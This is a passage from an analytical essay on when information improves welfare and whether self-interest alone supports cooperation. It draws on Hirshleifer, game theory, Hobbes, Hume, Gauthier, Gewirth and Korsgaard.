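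Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a milder version of this in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days when it will measure particulate pollution, and many sites measure only every sixth day. Satellite data from 2001 to 2013 showed 1.6% less particulate pollution around these sites on monitored days than on other days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit. Sites that measured every day showed no detectable gap, and the gap at other sites disappeared after monitoring ended. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts.

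The gap came from lower pollution on monitored days, not from extra pollution on the others. The study therefore shows that people respond to the calendar, but not how much cleaner the air would be if the agency kept the calendar secret.

A 1977 American law prohibits advance notice of mine inspections, according to *MSHA*, a 2012 U.S. Department of Labor news release about its mine safety agency. The release also reports that the superintendent of the Upper Big Branch mine admitted conspiring to give such notice and to alter the mine's ventilation before inspectors could get underground.

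### When information reliably helps everyone

A single agent's information can't lower expected total welfare if total welfare equals a positive multiple of the agent's utility plus a term that the agent's choice doesn't affect. In symbols, *W*(*a*, *s*) = *k* × *U*(*a*, *s*) + *c*(*s*), where *a* is the act, *s* is the state of the world and *k* is a positive number that is the same in every state. The term *c* can differ between states. The act with the highest expected utility then also has the highest expected welfare, whatever the agent knows, so Good's theorem applies to total welfare as well as to the agent's utility.

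The landowner who gives her neighbours' welfare a weight of 1 meets this condition, with *k* equal to 1. But the condition doesn't require kindness, because a completely selfish manager would also meet it if she cared only about money and her contract paid her 1% of everyone's combined gains and losses.

It matters that *k* is the same in every state. Suppose a dose is lethal with probability 0.6, and a physician values a safe dose at +1 and a lethal one at −1. The patient's welfare rises by 1 with a safe dose but falls by 10 with a lethal one. In either state, the physician prefers whatever is better for the patient. Without a test, she withholds the dose and the patient's welfare is 0. With a test that is right 80% of the time, she gives the dose after a "safe" result, and the patient's expected welfare is 0.32 × 1 − 0.12 × 10 = −0.88. A perfect test would raise it to 0.4. If *k* varies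 between states, only information that fully reveals the state is guaranteed not to do harm.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The survey of the landowner's stone helped her neighbours even when she gave their welfare no weight. But this benefit depended on the particular payoffs, so nobody could have relied on it.

The factory owner fails the condition when no inspector is coming, because he then prefers to dump the waste even though total welfare is higher if he treats it. One remedy is for the authorities to measure every discharge and charge him 20 for each one. Treating the waste then costs him 4 and dumping it costs him 20, whether or not an inspector is coming, so he treats it and the clerk's tip is worth nothing to him. If we count the revenue as a gain to whoever receives it, total welfare is −4 when he treats and −20 when he dumps, the same as his own payoffs.

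Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A charge of 5 would also have made this owner treat his waste, but if treatment came to cost 15, he would dump it and cause damage of 20. With a charge of 20, he dumps only if treatment costs more than the damage, and in that case dumping is better overall.

The charge works only if the authorities know how much damage a discharge does and can measure every discharge. If the owner knew when the meter was off, he would dump then. Measuring constantly also costs more. Zou cites a 1993 estimate from the Environmental Protection Agency that a site monitoring particulates costs about $41,000 a year to run if it measures daily and $21,000 if it measures every sixth day.

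### The Hirshleifer effect

The factory owner gained from his tip, but in other cases information leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a rice grower will harvest 100 if it rains and nothing if it is sunny, and the reverse is true for a grape grower. Rain and sun are equally likely. Each grower's utility is the square root of what they end up with, so the first 50 matters more to them than the second 50.

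If they agree in advance to share whatever grows, each gets 50 in any weather, with a utility of about 7.07. If a perfect forecaster announces the weather before they make this agreement, the grower who will have 100 has no reason to share it. Before the announcement, each grower therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A certain income of 25 would have the same utility, so each would give up as much as half of their insured 50 to prevent the forecast.

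This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that learning leaves the agent's options unchanged. Here, the announcement removes the option to buy insurance, because nobody will insure someone against a loss that is already certain.

If the forecaster tells only the rice grower, and the grape grower suspects nothing, the rice grower will agree to share only when she knows it will be sunny. Her expected utility rises to about 8.54 and the grape grower's falls to about 3.54. But if he knows she has seen the forecast, he can infer from her willingness to share that it will be sunny, so he refuses. Both expected utilities then return to 5.

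The loss of insurance through early news is called the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (2005), Hatchondo credits Jacques Drèze with identifying the possibility first. Hatchondo also describes a survey of people from families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% declined a free genetic test. Fear of losing health insurance was one of their reasons, but the figure doesn't show how many would have taken the test without that fear.

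Hirshleifer focused on the difference between private and public news. In his main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year in a good state or 80 in a bad one. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out in only one of the two states. Someone who secretly learns that the good state is coming can sell his claims on the bad state for 40 units of present corn, although he knows they are worthless, and use the proceeds to buy claims on about 133 more units in the good state. His trading partners bear the loss. If everyone learns the news at once, nobody buys the worthless claims, prices adjust, and everyone consumes what they would have consumed anyway. People may therefore spend real resources on getting valuable news first, even though it is worth nothing to the community.

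Public news can help people if they can use it to produce more. Hirshleifer supposes that each person can invest one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more units next year, but must choose which of the two states the extra corn will come in. At the original prices, investing for the bad state pays better, because corn is scarcer in that state and claims on it cost more. If everyone learns that the good state is coming, they all invest for that state, and there is more corn to eat. But if only one person learns this, he will still invest for the bad state, although he knows the investment will yield nothing, because he can sell its future yield before the others find out. An early public forecast could likewise help our two growers. If it came before planting and both could grow either crop, each might harvest 100 and have a utility of 10, more than any insurance could give them.

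Timing matters in another way, since an announcement does no harm to people who have already insured each other. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in certain markets for sharing risk. Hatchondo lists markets with no overall risk among the cases where this typically happens, and the growers are an example, since their combined harvest is always 100. In Hatchondo's own model, however, more precise information can help people share risk by reducing disagreements that had discouraged them from trading. According to *The Two Faces of Information*, people who know what is coming can also protect themselves. So the Hirshleifer effect is a good reason to ask when news will arrive and what people could do with it, but it doesn't support secrecy in general.

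### Several agents with aligned aims

The growers cared only about their own harvests, but when several people are choosing, better information can lower total welfare even if each person's aims match it. In *The Cost of Informing Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Maximum Coverage Problems*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and Marden (2023) studied agents who choose which resources to cover. Each resource has a value, and a second agent covering the same resource adds nothing. In their main case, each agent's utility is what that agent adds to total welfare. With the other agents' choices held fixed, total welfare is therefore the agent's utility plus a constant, so every agent meets the alignment condition.

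Their example also works with two relief teams and three villages. The northern team can go to village A or village B, and the southern team can go to B or C. Help is worth 1 in A and nothing in C. In B it is worth 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 1.01 with probability 0.9, an average of 0.999. If the teams know only the average, the northern team goes to A, the southern team goes to B, and total welfare is 1.999.

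Suppose both teams learn the true value of helping B. If it is 0.9, they go to the same villages as before and total welfare is 1.9. If it is 1.01, there are two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. In one, the teams again go to A and B, and total welfare is 2.01. In the other, the northern team goes to B because help is worth slightly more there, and the southern team goes to C, so total welfare is only 1.01. Neither team has a reason to move, because the northern team would lose 0.01 by going to A and the southern team would gain nothing by going to B, which already has help.

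If the teams always end up in the worse equilibrium, informing them lowers expected welfare from 1.999 to 1.099. The loss approaches half as the higher value becomes almost certain and the gap between the two values shrinks. Ferguson and colleagues proved that in problems of this kind, information can't reduce the welfare of the worst equilibrium by more than half and never reduces the welfare of the best one. Information can also raise expected welfare tenfold, for example when only one of ten sites has any value and a single agent, who can visit only one, is told which it is.

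The southern team gains nothing by staying in C, but the bad outcome does not depend on this. If help in C were worth 0.01, the team would lose by moving to B alone, and total welfare would still be only 1.02. The theorem's main limitation is that it covers only the worst equilibrium, not how often agents reach it. In this example, a short conversation between the teams could prevent the bad outcome.

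The agents' designer could also give them different aims. Under one rule that Ferguson and colleagues examined, information can't lower the worst equilibrium's welfare below about 63% of what it was, but the best equilibrium's welfare can fall by just as much. *Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which a single outcome is best for all the players, and more information can benefit every one of them. That outcome is an equilibrium, and it is at least as good for every player as any equilibrium they could reach with less information. There may still be worse equilibria, however.

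Blackwell's ranking of information sources can also fail because of how other people respond. Ho (2025), in *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty*, considers applicants who learn which university programmes suit them only after receiving offers. Better information changes which offers they accept, which changes how many offers each programme makes. In one of Ho's examples, every applicant has at least as much information as before, but none is better off and an applicant who has learned more is strictly worse off. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed set of options.

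*Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) considers people who choose from fixed options and learn from what others do. A shopper, for example, may see how many people have bought a product without seeing what they knew about it. Better private information can change what people buy in a way that makes their purchases less informative to later shoppers. If everyone could see earlier shoppers' private information directly, better information would never make anyone worse off.

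### What the first welfare theorem promises

Someone might reply that markets turn self-interest into a benefit for everyone. The nearest thing to a proof of this is the first welfare theorem. In its usual form, it assumes the following:

- There is a market for everything people care about, including claims that pay out only in a particular state of the world.
- Nobody is powerful enough to influence prices.
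- There are no externalities.
- Traders have the same information.
- Everyone would always prefer a little more of something.

Under these conditions, any market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means no feasible change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem holds even if the traders don't care about each other.

The factory violates the condition about externalities, and the result isn't Pareto efficient. When no inspector is coming, the owner saves 4 by dumping and the neighbours lose 20. If the neighbours paid him 10 to treat the waste, he would be 6 better off than if he dumped it, and they would be 10 better off. A market in discharges could produce a bargain like this, but there may be too many neighbours to organise one.

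Malice also creates an externality. If one trader enjoys another's poverty, the second trader's consumption directly affects the first trader's utility, and ordinary markets do not price that effect.

Even when all the conditions hold, Pareto efficiency is much weaker than maximal welfare. After the forecast, one grower has 100 and the other has nothing. This is Pareto efficient, because the only way to help the second grower is to take something from the first. But their utilities, added on a common scale, total 10, and an equal split would raise that to about 14.14. The theorem takes what people own at the start as given, so a market that meets all its conditions can still leave someone who starts with nothing to sell unable to buy food.

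## When self-interest leads to cooperation, and when it does not

The first welfare theorem assumes that people keep their bargains. A trader who cares only about himself would often do better to take the goods and not pay, so something has to stop him. An old idea is that enlightened self-interest is enough, because cheats lose more in the long run than they gain. If this were true of all wrongdoing, someone with sociopathic preferences would have reason to behave as well as anyone else.

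### A single round

Two farmers on opposite sides of a hill harvest on the same day. Working alone, each gets a payoff of 3. Each can send a worker over the hill, which lowers his own payoff by 2 and raises the other farmer's by 6. Neither knows what the other has done until the evening, and each cares only about his own payoff.

| A farmer's own payoff | The other sends a worker | The other does not |
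|---|---|---|
| He sends a worker | 7 | 1 |
| He does not | 9 | 3 |

A farmer who keeps his worker at home gets 9 instead of 7 if the other farmer sends one, and 3 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. Keeping the worker at home therefore dominates sending him, meaning it is better whatever the other farmer does. Both farmers keep their workers at home and get 3 each, although they could have had 7 each. Each worker sent would have raised the farmers' total by 4, so each farmer rejects the option that maximises welfare. Better information wouldn't help, because neither would change his choice if he knew what the other was going to do.

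Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call helping "cooperation" and not helping "defection", and they label the payoffs *T* for the temptation to defect alone (9), *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation (7), *P* for the punishment of mutual defection (3) and *S* for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers a deal to two bank robbers. Each robber is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Cooperation in this sense is good for the players but not necessarily for others, such as the bank, which would prefer the robbers to confess.

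The farmers defect because they give too little weight to each other's payoffs. If a farmer gives his neighbour's payoff a weight of *w*, as the landowner did with her neighbours, sending a worker changes his utility by −2 + 6*w*. He will therefore help even in a single round if *w* is more than one third.

### Repeated play

Now suppose the farmers face this choice at every harvest and don't know which will be the last. Each follows a rule that game theorists call GRIM, helping until someone fails to help and then never helping again. Let *d* be the weight a farmer gives to the next harvest compared with this one. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next harvest, or both. If he thinks another harvest is 90% likely and values it at 80% of this one, *d* is 0.72.

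1. If he always helps, he gets 7 + 7*d* + 7*d*² and so on, which adds up to 7/(1 − *d*).
2. If he defects now, he gets 9 today and 3 at every later harvest, which adds up to 9 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*).
3. Helping is at least as good if 7/(1 − *d*) ≥ 9 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 7 ≥ 9 − 6*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/3.

In general, the weight on the next round, *d*, must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) for helping to be at least as good as defecting. If *d* is 1/2, helping is worth 14 and defecting 12. If *d* is 1/4, helping is worth about 9.3 and defecting 10. The threat to stop helping is credible, because a farmer who expects no more help gains nothing by giving any.

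So two farmers who are indifferent to each other may help each other for decades. Spite is harder to restrain because it raises the threshold. If each farmer gives the other's payoff a weight of *w*, the threshold becomes (2 − 6*w*)/(6 − 2*w*), which is about 0.71 when *w* is −0.5 and 1 when *w* is −1. At −1, a farmer cares only about how far ahead he is. The two farmers' payoffs are equal whether both help or both refuse, so he is no worse off by that measure if cooperation ends.

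GRIM never cooperates again after its partner defects. A gentler rule, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to enter computer programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It also won a second tournament, even though all 63 entrants had received the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success partly to never defecting first, a feature shared by the top eight programs in the first tournament.

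The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit-for-tat came only fourteenth out of fifty in a similar tournament about twenty years later. It also does badly against itself when players make mistakes, because one wrong move starts a long series of retaliations. If both players occasionally slip, their average payoff in a long enough game falls to that of two players who choose at random, which is 5 for the farmers instead of 7. Forgiving some defections helps, and by a formula the entry takes from Molander, the farmers could forgive up to two in every three without giving stingier players an advantage.

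### What repetition cannot guarantee

Cooperation can break down if the farmers know which harvest will be the last. Both defect in that harvest because they have no future cooperation to protect. Nothing they do in the harvest before it can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The argument requires each farmer to be certain that the other will follow it. Suppose ten harvests remain, which a farmer values equally, and he thinks his neighbour either follows GRIM or will never help. He could help until the last harvest and then defect, stopping earlier if his neighbour does not help. Compared with never helping, this plan gains him 4 in each of nine harvests if the neighbour follows GRIM, and loses him 2 once if not. The plan is better than never helping if the chance that the neighbour follows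 GRIM is more than 1 in 19. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people play long games in much the same way whether or not they know the length, except in the last few rounds. In practice, the danger is therefore mostly near the end, when a partner is about to retire or leave town.

Cooperation also isn't the only stable outcome. If both farmers expect never to receive help, neither can gain by offering it, however much they value the future. The folk theorem implies that, when the future matters enough, there are equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation, including some that are exploitative. Suppose one farmer always helps while the other helps only at every second harvest, and both stop for good if either departs from this pattern. The first averages 4 and the second averages 8. The arrangement is stable if each farmer gives the next harvest a weight of at least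 about 0.77, because the exploited farmer still does better than he would alone. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, therefore argues that endless or open-ended repetition is not a satisfactory solution to the problem.

Self-interested players ignore how their cooperation affects outsiders. Two firms that keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more. When cooperation harms outsiders (a negative externality), longer relationships can make things worse.

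### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who believes there is no such thing as justice. The Foole thinks that since everyone must look after himself, it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever that is in one's interest.

Hobbes thinks an agreement doesn't bind if neither side has yet performed and nobody can enforce it, since whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. His reply to the Foole concerns agreements that someone can enforce or that the other side has already carried out. He argues first that whether a choice is reasonable depends on what the chooser could foresee, so a cheat who gets away with it by luck has still chosen badly, like King Carl attacking before the blizzard. Second, no one can survive for long without allies, and a group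 will accept or keep a known promise-breaker only by mistake, so he can't reasonably stake his safety on their making one.

This is a good argument when exposure is likely or ruinous. If someone would gain 2 units of welfare by breaking an agreement but lose 1,000 if the group excluded him, any chance of exposure greater than 1 in 500 is enough to deter him. But some cheats have good evidence that nobody will find out, so they are relying on other people's predictable mistakes rather than on luck. Exposure also does less harm to a dying man, who has little further need of allies, and to a swindler who moves between towns and can keep finding partners who don't know what he has done.

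Hobbes can't answer these cases by saying that breaking an agreement is wrong. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* points out that the Foole argues from Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, and that their views are very close. The best defence of Hobbes is that people are poor judges of their own chances of escaping detection, and that a firm policy of honesty is safer when a single mistake could be fatal. That policy is sound for most people, but only because they misjudge the evidence. Someone who estimates the risks correctly will still find some agreements worth breaking.

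Hobbes's main remedy is political. He holds that covenants become valid only when a civil power is strong enough to make people keep them. Such a power can punish a cheat when his partners cannot, even in a final round. But it still has to catch him, and it needs a reason to protect the people he cheats.

### The sensible knave

A century later, David Hume described a more careful opponent, the sensible knave, in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and that society couldn't survive without respect for property. He therefore follows the general rule, but breaks it when a dishonest act would make him richer without much damage to society.

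We can use the farmers' payoffs to work out when a knave should cheat. Suppose he can send a worker with secret instructions to do nothing, and his neighbour may blame the poor harvest on the weather. The knave values a payoff at the next harvest at 0.9 times the same payoff today. If he lost his neighbour's cooperation, he would lose 4 at every later harvest, equivalent to losing 36 today, while cheating once gains him 2. If he otherwise intends to be honest, he should cheat whenever the chance of discovery is below 2/36, or about 5.6%. His neighbour might see only honest conduct for years, but the knave would still have no reason to be honest when nobody could check.

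Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will satisfy him. But he replies that decent people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and that they value peace of mind and a clear conscience. He also argues that knaves who intend to cheat only in moderation give in to some larger temptation, get caught and lose everyone's trust, and that even those who are never caught have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

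The point about temptation is serious for actual people, who often fail to stick to a policy of cheating only when it is safe. It does not apply to the abstract callous agent, who by definition weighs each option patiently. That agent also loses no peace of mind by cheating. The appeal to conscience gives a reason only to people who have a conscience, and Hume admits that a man whose heart does not rebel at villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

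Hume also argues that a man who could remake his character completely should choose benevolence as the basis of his happiness, because kindness is pleasant in itself, leaves agreeable memories and earns goodwill, whereas other people resent success won by greed or ambition. This is perhaps the strongest case for saying that the knave harms himself, since it doesn't depend on his getting caught. But the argument holds for him only if benevolence would satisfy him more than the alternatives and he can acquire it. Hume himself recognises the second difficulty when he says that people fail in their duty to society because they do not feel generous, not because they wouldn't wish to be.

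### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to defend morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest, without relying on benevolent feelings. He argues that people would do better to become constrained maximisers whatever they want, even if they care nothing for anybody else. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair and mutually beneficial agreement with partners she expects to do the same, even if she could gain by breaking it. With anyone else, she pursues her own interest, as a straightforward maximiser does with everyone.

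Hume's example of two grain farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, shows the appeal of constrained maximisation. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and they never expect to deal with each other again. If the first to receive help is a straightforward maximiser, he won't return it. His neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help. A constrained maximiser would return the help. If her neighbour can tell that she would, he helps her, and both end up with 7 instead of 3. Unlike GRIM, her disposition produces cooperation in a final round.

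Everything depends on the neighbour being able to tell. Gauthier assumed that people are neither transparent nor opaque but translucent, so that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating. In all other meetings both sides defect and get 3. With the farmers' payoffs, the expected payoffs are:

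- **Constrained maximiser:** 3 + 4*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*. She gains 4 when she cooperates with someone like her and loses 2 when someone fools her.
- **Straightforward maximiser:** 3 + 6*rq*. He gains 6 whenever he fools a constrained maximiser.

Constraint pays if the first amount is greater than the second. Rearranged, this is Gauthier's inequality:

*p*/*q* > (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*) + [(1 − *r*)/*r*] × (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*)

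For the farmers, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the population is constrained, successful recognition must be more than twice as likely as successful deception. If only a tenth is constrained, it must be more than six times as likely. In an earlier version of his argument, Gauthier claimed that constrained maximisers do better because they have some chance of cooperating and straightforward maximisers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this is incorrect, because the chance must be high enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation.

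Gauthier's case for morality is weakest for the people who are best at deception, because the inequality can fail for them even when it holds for ordinary people. Suppose *r* is 0.5, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. Constrained maximisers expect 4.4 and ordinary straightforward maximisers expect 3.6. But a gifted liar who can fool constrained maximisers more than about 47% of the time expects more than 4.4, so it is in his interest to stay as he is.

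*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) repairs parts of the argument but finds a further fault. The inequality treats *r* as given, so it applies to one newcomer choosing how to behave among people who already follow fixed rules, not to a whole population of rational agents choosing at once. As *r* approaches zero, the required ratio of recognition to deception grows without limit, so the argument gives no one in a population of straightforward maximisers a reason to be the first to change.

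A disposition can also be useful without making the acts it produces rational. If a rich eccentric paid people to have a bad temper, it might be rational to take a pill that produced one, but that wouldn't make the resulting outbursts rational. Likewise, the farmer who has already received help today could gain 2 by staying at home tomorrow. Gauthier replies that a rational choice is one that expresses a rational disposition, and that nobody can have the benefits of being trustworthy while remaining free to break each promise when the time comes. This explains well why trustworthy people often prosper, but it doesn't give a reason to cooperate to someone who never became trustworthy and whose partner has trusted him by mistake. Chiotis (2012) adds in *Morals by Convention* that Gauthier doesn't explain how people would come to internalise the disposition.

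*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* replaces the special disposition with repeated play. Its agent is an ordinary maximiser who cooperates conditionally and defects only when doing so won't make others less likely to cooperate later. This avoids the problem of binding oneself but brings back the problem of the sensible knave, who behaves in exactly this way.

Full transparency would expose the knave, but self-interested people would still gain by exploiting anyone who would never retaliate. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that could read one another before choosing. One of them approximated Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Another, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperated only with programs that would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. The two did equally well against themselves, each other and unconditional defectors. Against a program that always cooperated,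 the constrained maximiser cooperated and got the reward payoff, while the reciprocal cooperator defected and got the higher temptation payoff.

### People who cannot retaliate

In the repeated game, self-interest protects a partner more the more they can retaliate. Let *x* be what a defector gets in each later round once his victim has retaliated. Cooperation then requires him to put a weight of at least 2/(9 − *x*) on the next round. If the victim can withdraw all help, *x* is 3 and the required weight is one third. If the victim can only reduce the defector's payoff to 6, it is two thirds. If *x* is 7 or more, no weight below 1 is enough. A labourer who would starve without his employer's wages may go on working however badly the employer treats him, so the employer can take 9 every season.

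Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, thought that hardly anyone was too weak to be a threat, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by secret plotting or by joining forces with others in the same danger. This gives a tyrant good reason to be careful, but it does not protect infants, animals or people too ill to plot, and people who are scattered or closely watched may be unable to join forces.

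Hume considers the extreme case earlier in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He says that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. Their safety would depend on our having humane feelings, which the knave lacks.

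Gauthier adds a condition, which he adapts from John Locke, on what people may do to one another before they bargain. As Lehning explains in *Right Constraints* (1990), it prohibits worsening other people's situation except to avoid worsening one's own. It doesn't require anyone to help others, so it would allow someone to walk past a drowning stranger. The condition would restrain the labourer's employer if he accepted it, but the employer has no self-interested reason to accept it if the labourer has nothing more to offer or threaten. Gauthier conceded that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth.

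Self-interest gives the strong more reason to protect the weak than this concession suggests. Anyone strong may later become old, ill or poor, so he has reason to support laws and customs that protect people in that condition, much as the growers had reason to insure each other before they knew the weather. The weak may also have relatives, employers or customers who would retaliate for them. These reasons protect many who can't defend themselves, but not those whose position the strong will never share and whom no powerful person cares about, such as farm animals, people in distant countries with nothing to trade, or generations not yet born.

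Enlightened self-interest can therefore produce much ordinary decency. A callous person has reason to pay debts, keep appointments and be polite to neighbours, colleagues and regular customers, as long as they would notice bad treatment and could do something about it. He has much less reason to be honest with a stranger he will never meet again, or with a partner who can't check what he says. He may have no self-interested reason to avoid harming someone who is powerless and has no protector, however serious the harm.

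## Arguments that consistency requires concern for others

An employer who exploits a labourer with no other income may be serving his own interests well. If he is still irrational, the fault must lie in his ends. Moral rationalists think reason can find such faults. Moore and Gottlieb write in *Self-interest* that rationalism is true if there is a moral argument that every rational being must accept. Its traditional opponent is the immoralist, who understands what morality requires and sees no reason to do it. His preferences may satisfy all four axioms, so rationalists look for some other commitment that he can't give up and try to derive concern for others from it.

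### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find this commitment in action itself. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept certain claims, whatever the purpose is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's own point of view. In outline:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. "Good" here means only worth achieving by my own standards, and even a burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense.
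2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must have them. Freedom is control over my behaviour through my own unforced choices. Well-being includes life, health, food and the other things that successful action generally requires.
3. I therefore have a right to freedom and well-being, so other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
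5. Every agent therefore has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It also requires us to help people who can't secure freedom and well-being by their own efforts, if we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves.

Step 5 moves from "I must value this in myself" to "I must value it in you." Anyone who has accepted the first three steps will find this move hard to resist. Suppose I say that I have the right only because I am American. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) shows why this fails. I would have to accept that I would have no right to freedom if I were not American, but according to step 3 I have the right as an agent, whatever else I am. Even Bernard Williams, who rejects this kind of argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), agrees that if being an agent is enough to give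 me the right, it is enough to give it to you.

The dispute is mainly about step 3. Gewirth defends it by contradiction in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* Suppose I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom alone. Then they may take it away, which means it is permissible for me not to have it. But I have already accepted that I must have it.

Martin Golding objected that an immoralist can decline to talk about rights. He doesn't say others ought to leave him alone, but he doesn't permit them to interfere either. Gewirth replied that the immoralist can't avoid talking about rights. If something threatens his life and he can escape only by taking a certain step, he must think he ought to take it. He must then think he ought to be free to take it, and so that other people ought not to stop him.

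This reply doesn't work. If a chess player can win only by castling, she ought to castle, given her aim, and she would like nothing to prevent it. It doesn't follow that her opponent ought to let her, because he doesn't share her aim. Williams similarly objects that one person's wants or needs "are not necessarily reasons for another's doing anything" (quoted in Beyleveld, *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*).

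Beyleveld defends Gewirth by saying that Williams attacked an argument Gewirth didn't make. In Beyleveld's version, I ought to defend my freedom and well-being unless I am willing to suffer their loss, and I can't deny this without failing to understand what it is to be an agent. Since the requirement comes from agency, which other people share, he concludes that I must treat their freedom and well-being as binding on me too. But he starts from a requirement that each agent defend her own freedom and well-being. If we apply it to everyone, then I ought to defend mine and you ought to defend yours. Two people fighting over a lifebelt could both follow that principle.

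A more recent defence, *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), argues that prudence requires people to identify with the role of an agent in general. If true, this would close the gap, but a callous person can say that she needs freedom for her own particular purposes and has no interest in that role.

An immoralist who rejects step 3 can no longer claim that someone who enslaves him violates his rights, or that his own need for freedom gives that person a reason to stop. He can only resist, threaten or bargain. Most people would find this hard to accept, because they don't merely dislike being mistreated but resent it. But someone with purely sociopathic preferences need not resent anything, so he can reject the step without contradiction.

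Even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, it wouldn't require anyone to maximise total welfare. If the quarry only spoiled the neighbours' view, for example, the landowner could lease to it without interfering with anything they need in order to act. Gewirth also says that people who lack the abilities needed for agency have these rights to a lesser degree, so his principle gives less protection to some of the people whom self-interest also leaves unprotected.

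### Korsgaard's argument from one's own humanity

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), also starts from what a person must value in order to act, but she doesn't think that consistency alone can take us from there to concern for others. The first part of her argument has four steps:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it really gives them a reason to act. They need an answer before they can act on it.
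2. To answer, a person needs a principle that expresses her view of who she is. Korsgaard calls this view a practical identity, meaning a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She might see herself as a parent, a citizen or the steward of her own interests.
3. She can give up many particular identities, but not the need to have some identity. That need comes from her humanity, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective creature who requires reasons.
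4. Her particular identities can therefore give her reasons only if it matters that creatures like her live by their identities. If she acts for any reason at all, she must value her own humanity.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel questions the start of this argument, asking why the reflective self has to decide whether to endorse a desire at all. Korsgaard holds that even someone who always follows the desire of the moment treats that desire as a reason, and so has adopted a principle. Her view is plausible for someone who deliberates, as the patient callous agent does.

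But the four steps show only that she must value her own humanity. Korsgaard accepts the usual objection to using consistency to extend this conclusion to other people. Consistency can require me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons just as mine gives me reasons, but "it does not force me to share in your reasons". She adds that even if it did, that would show only that I owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you well.

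Korsgaard extends her argument to other people by claiming that reasons are public, using an argument about language from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Wittgenstein's example, someone writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation that he could never describe to anybody else. If whatever seems to him to be S counts as S, he can't use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. A meaningful word needs a standard that its user could in principle share. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons, since a person can fail to follow them. She also compares responding to other people's reasons with understanding their words, which we can hardly help doing. If someone calls your name, you stop, or at least feel that you should explain why you can't.

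She then imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor was obliged to stop. If your objection would oblige him to stop simply because you are a person, the stranger's objection obliges you to stop too. This extends the argument from what you must value in yourself to what you must value in others.

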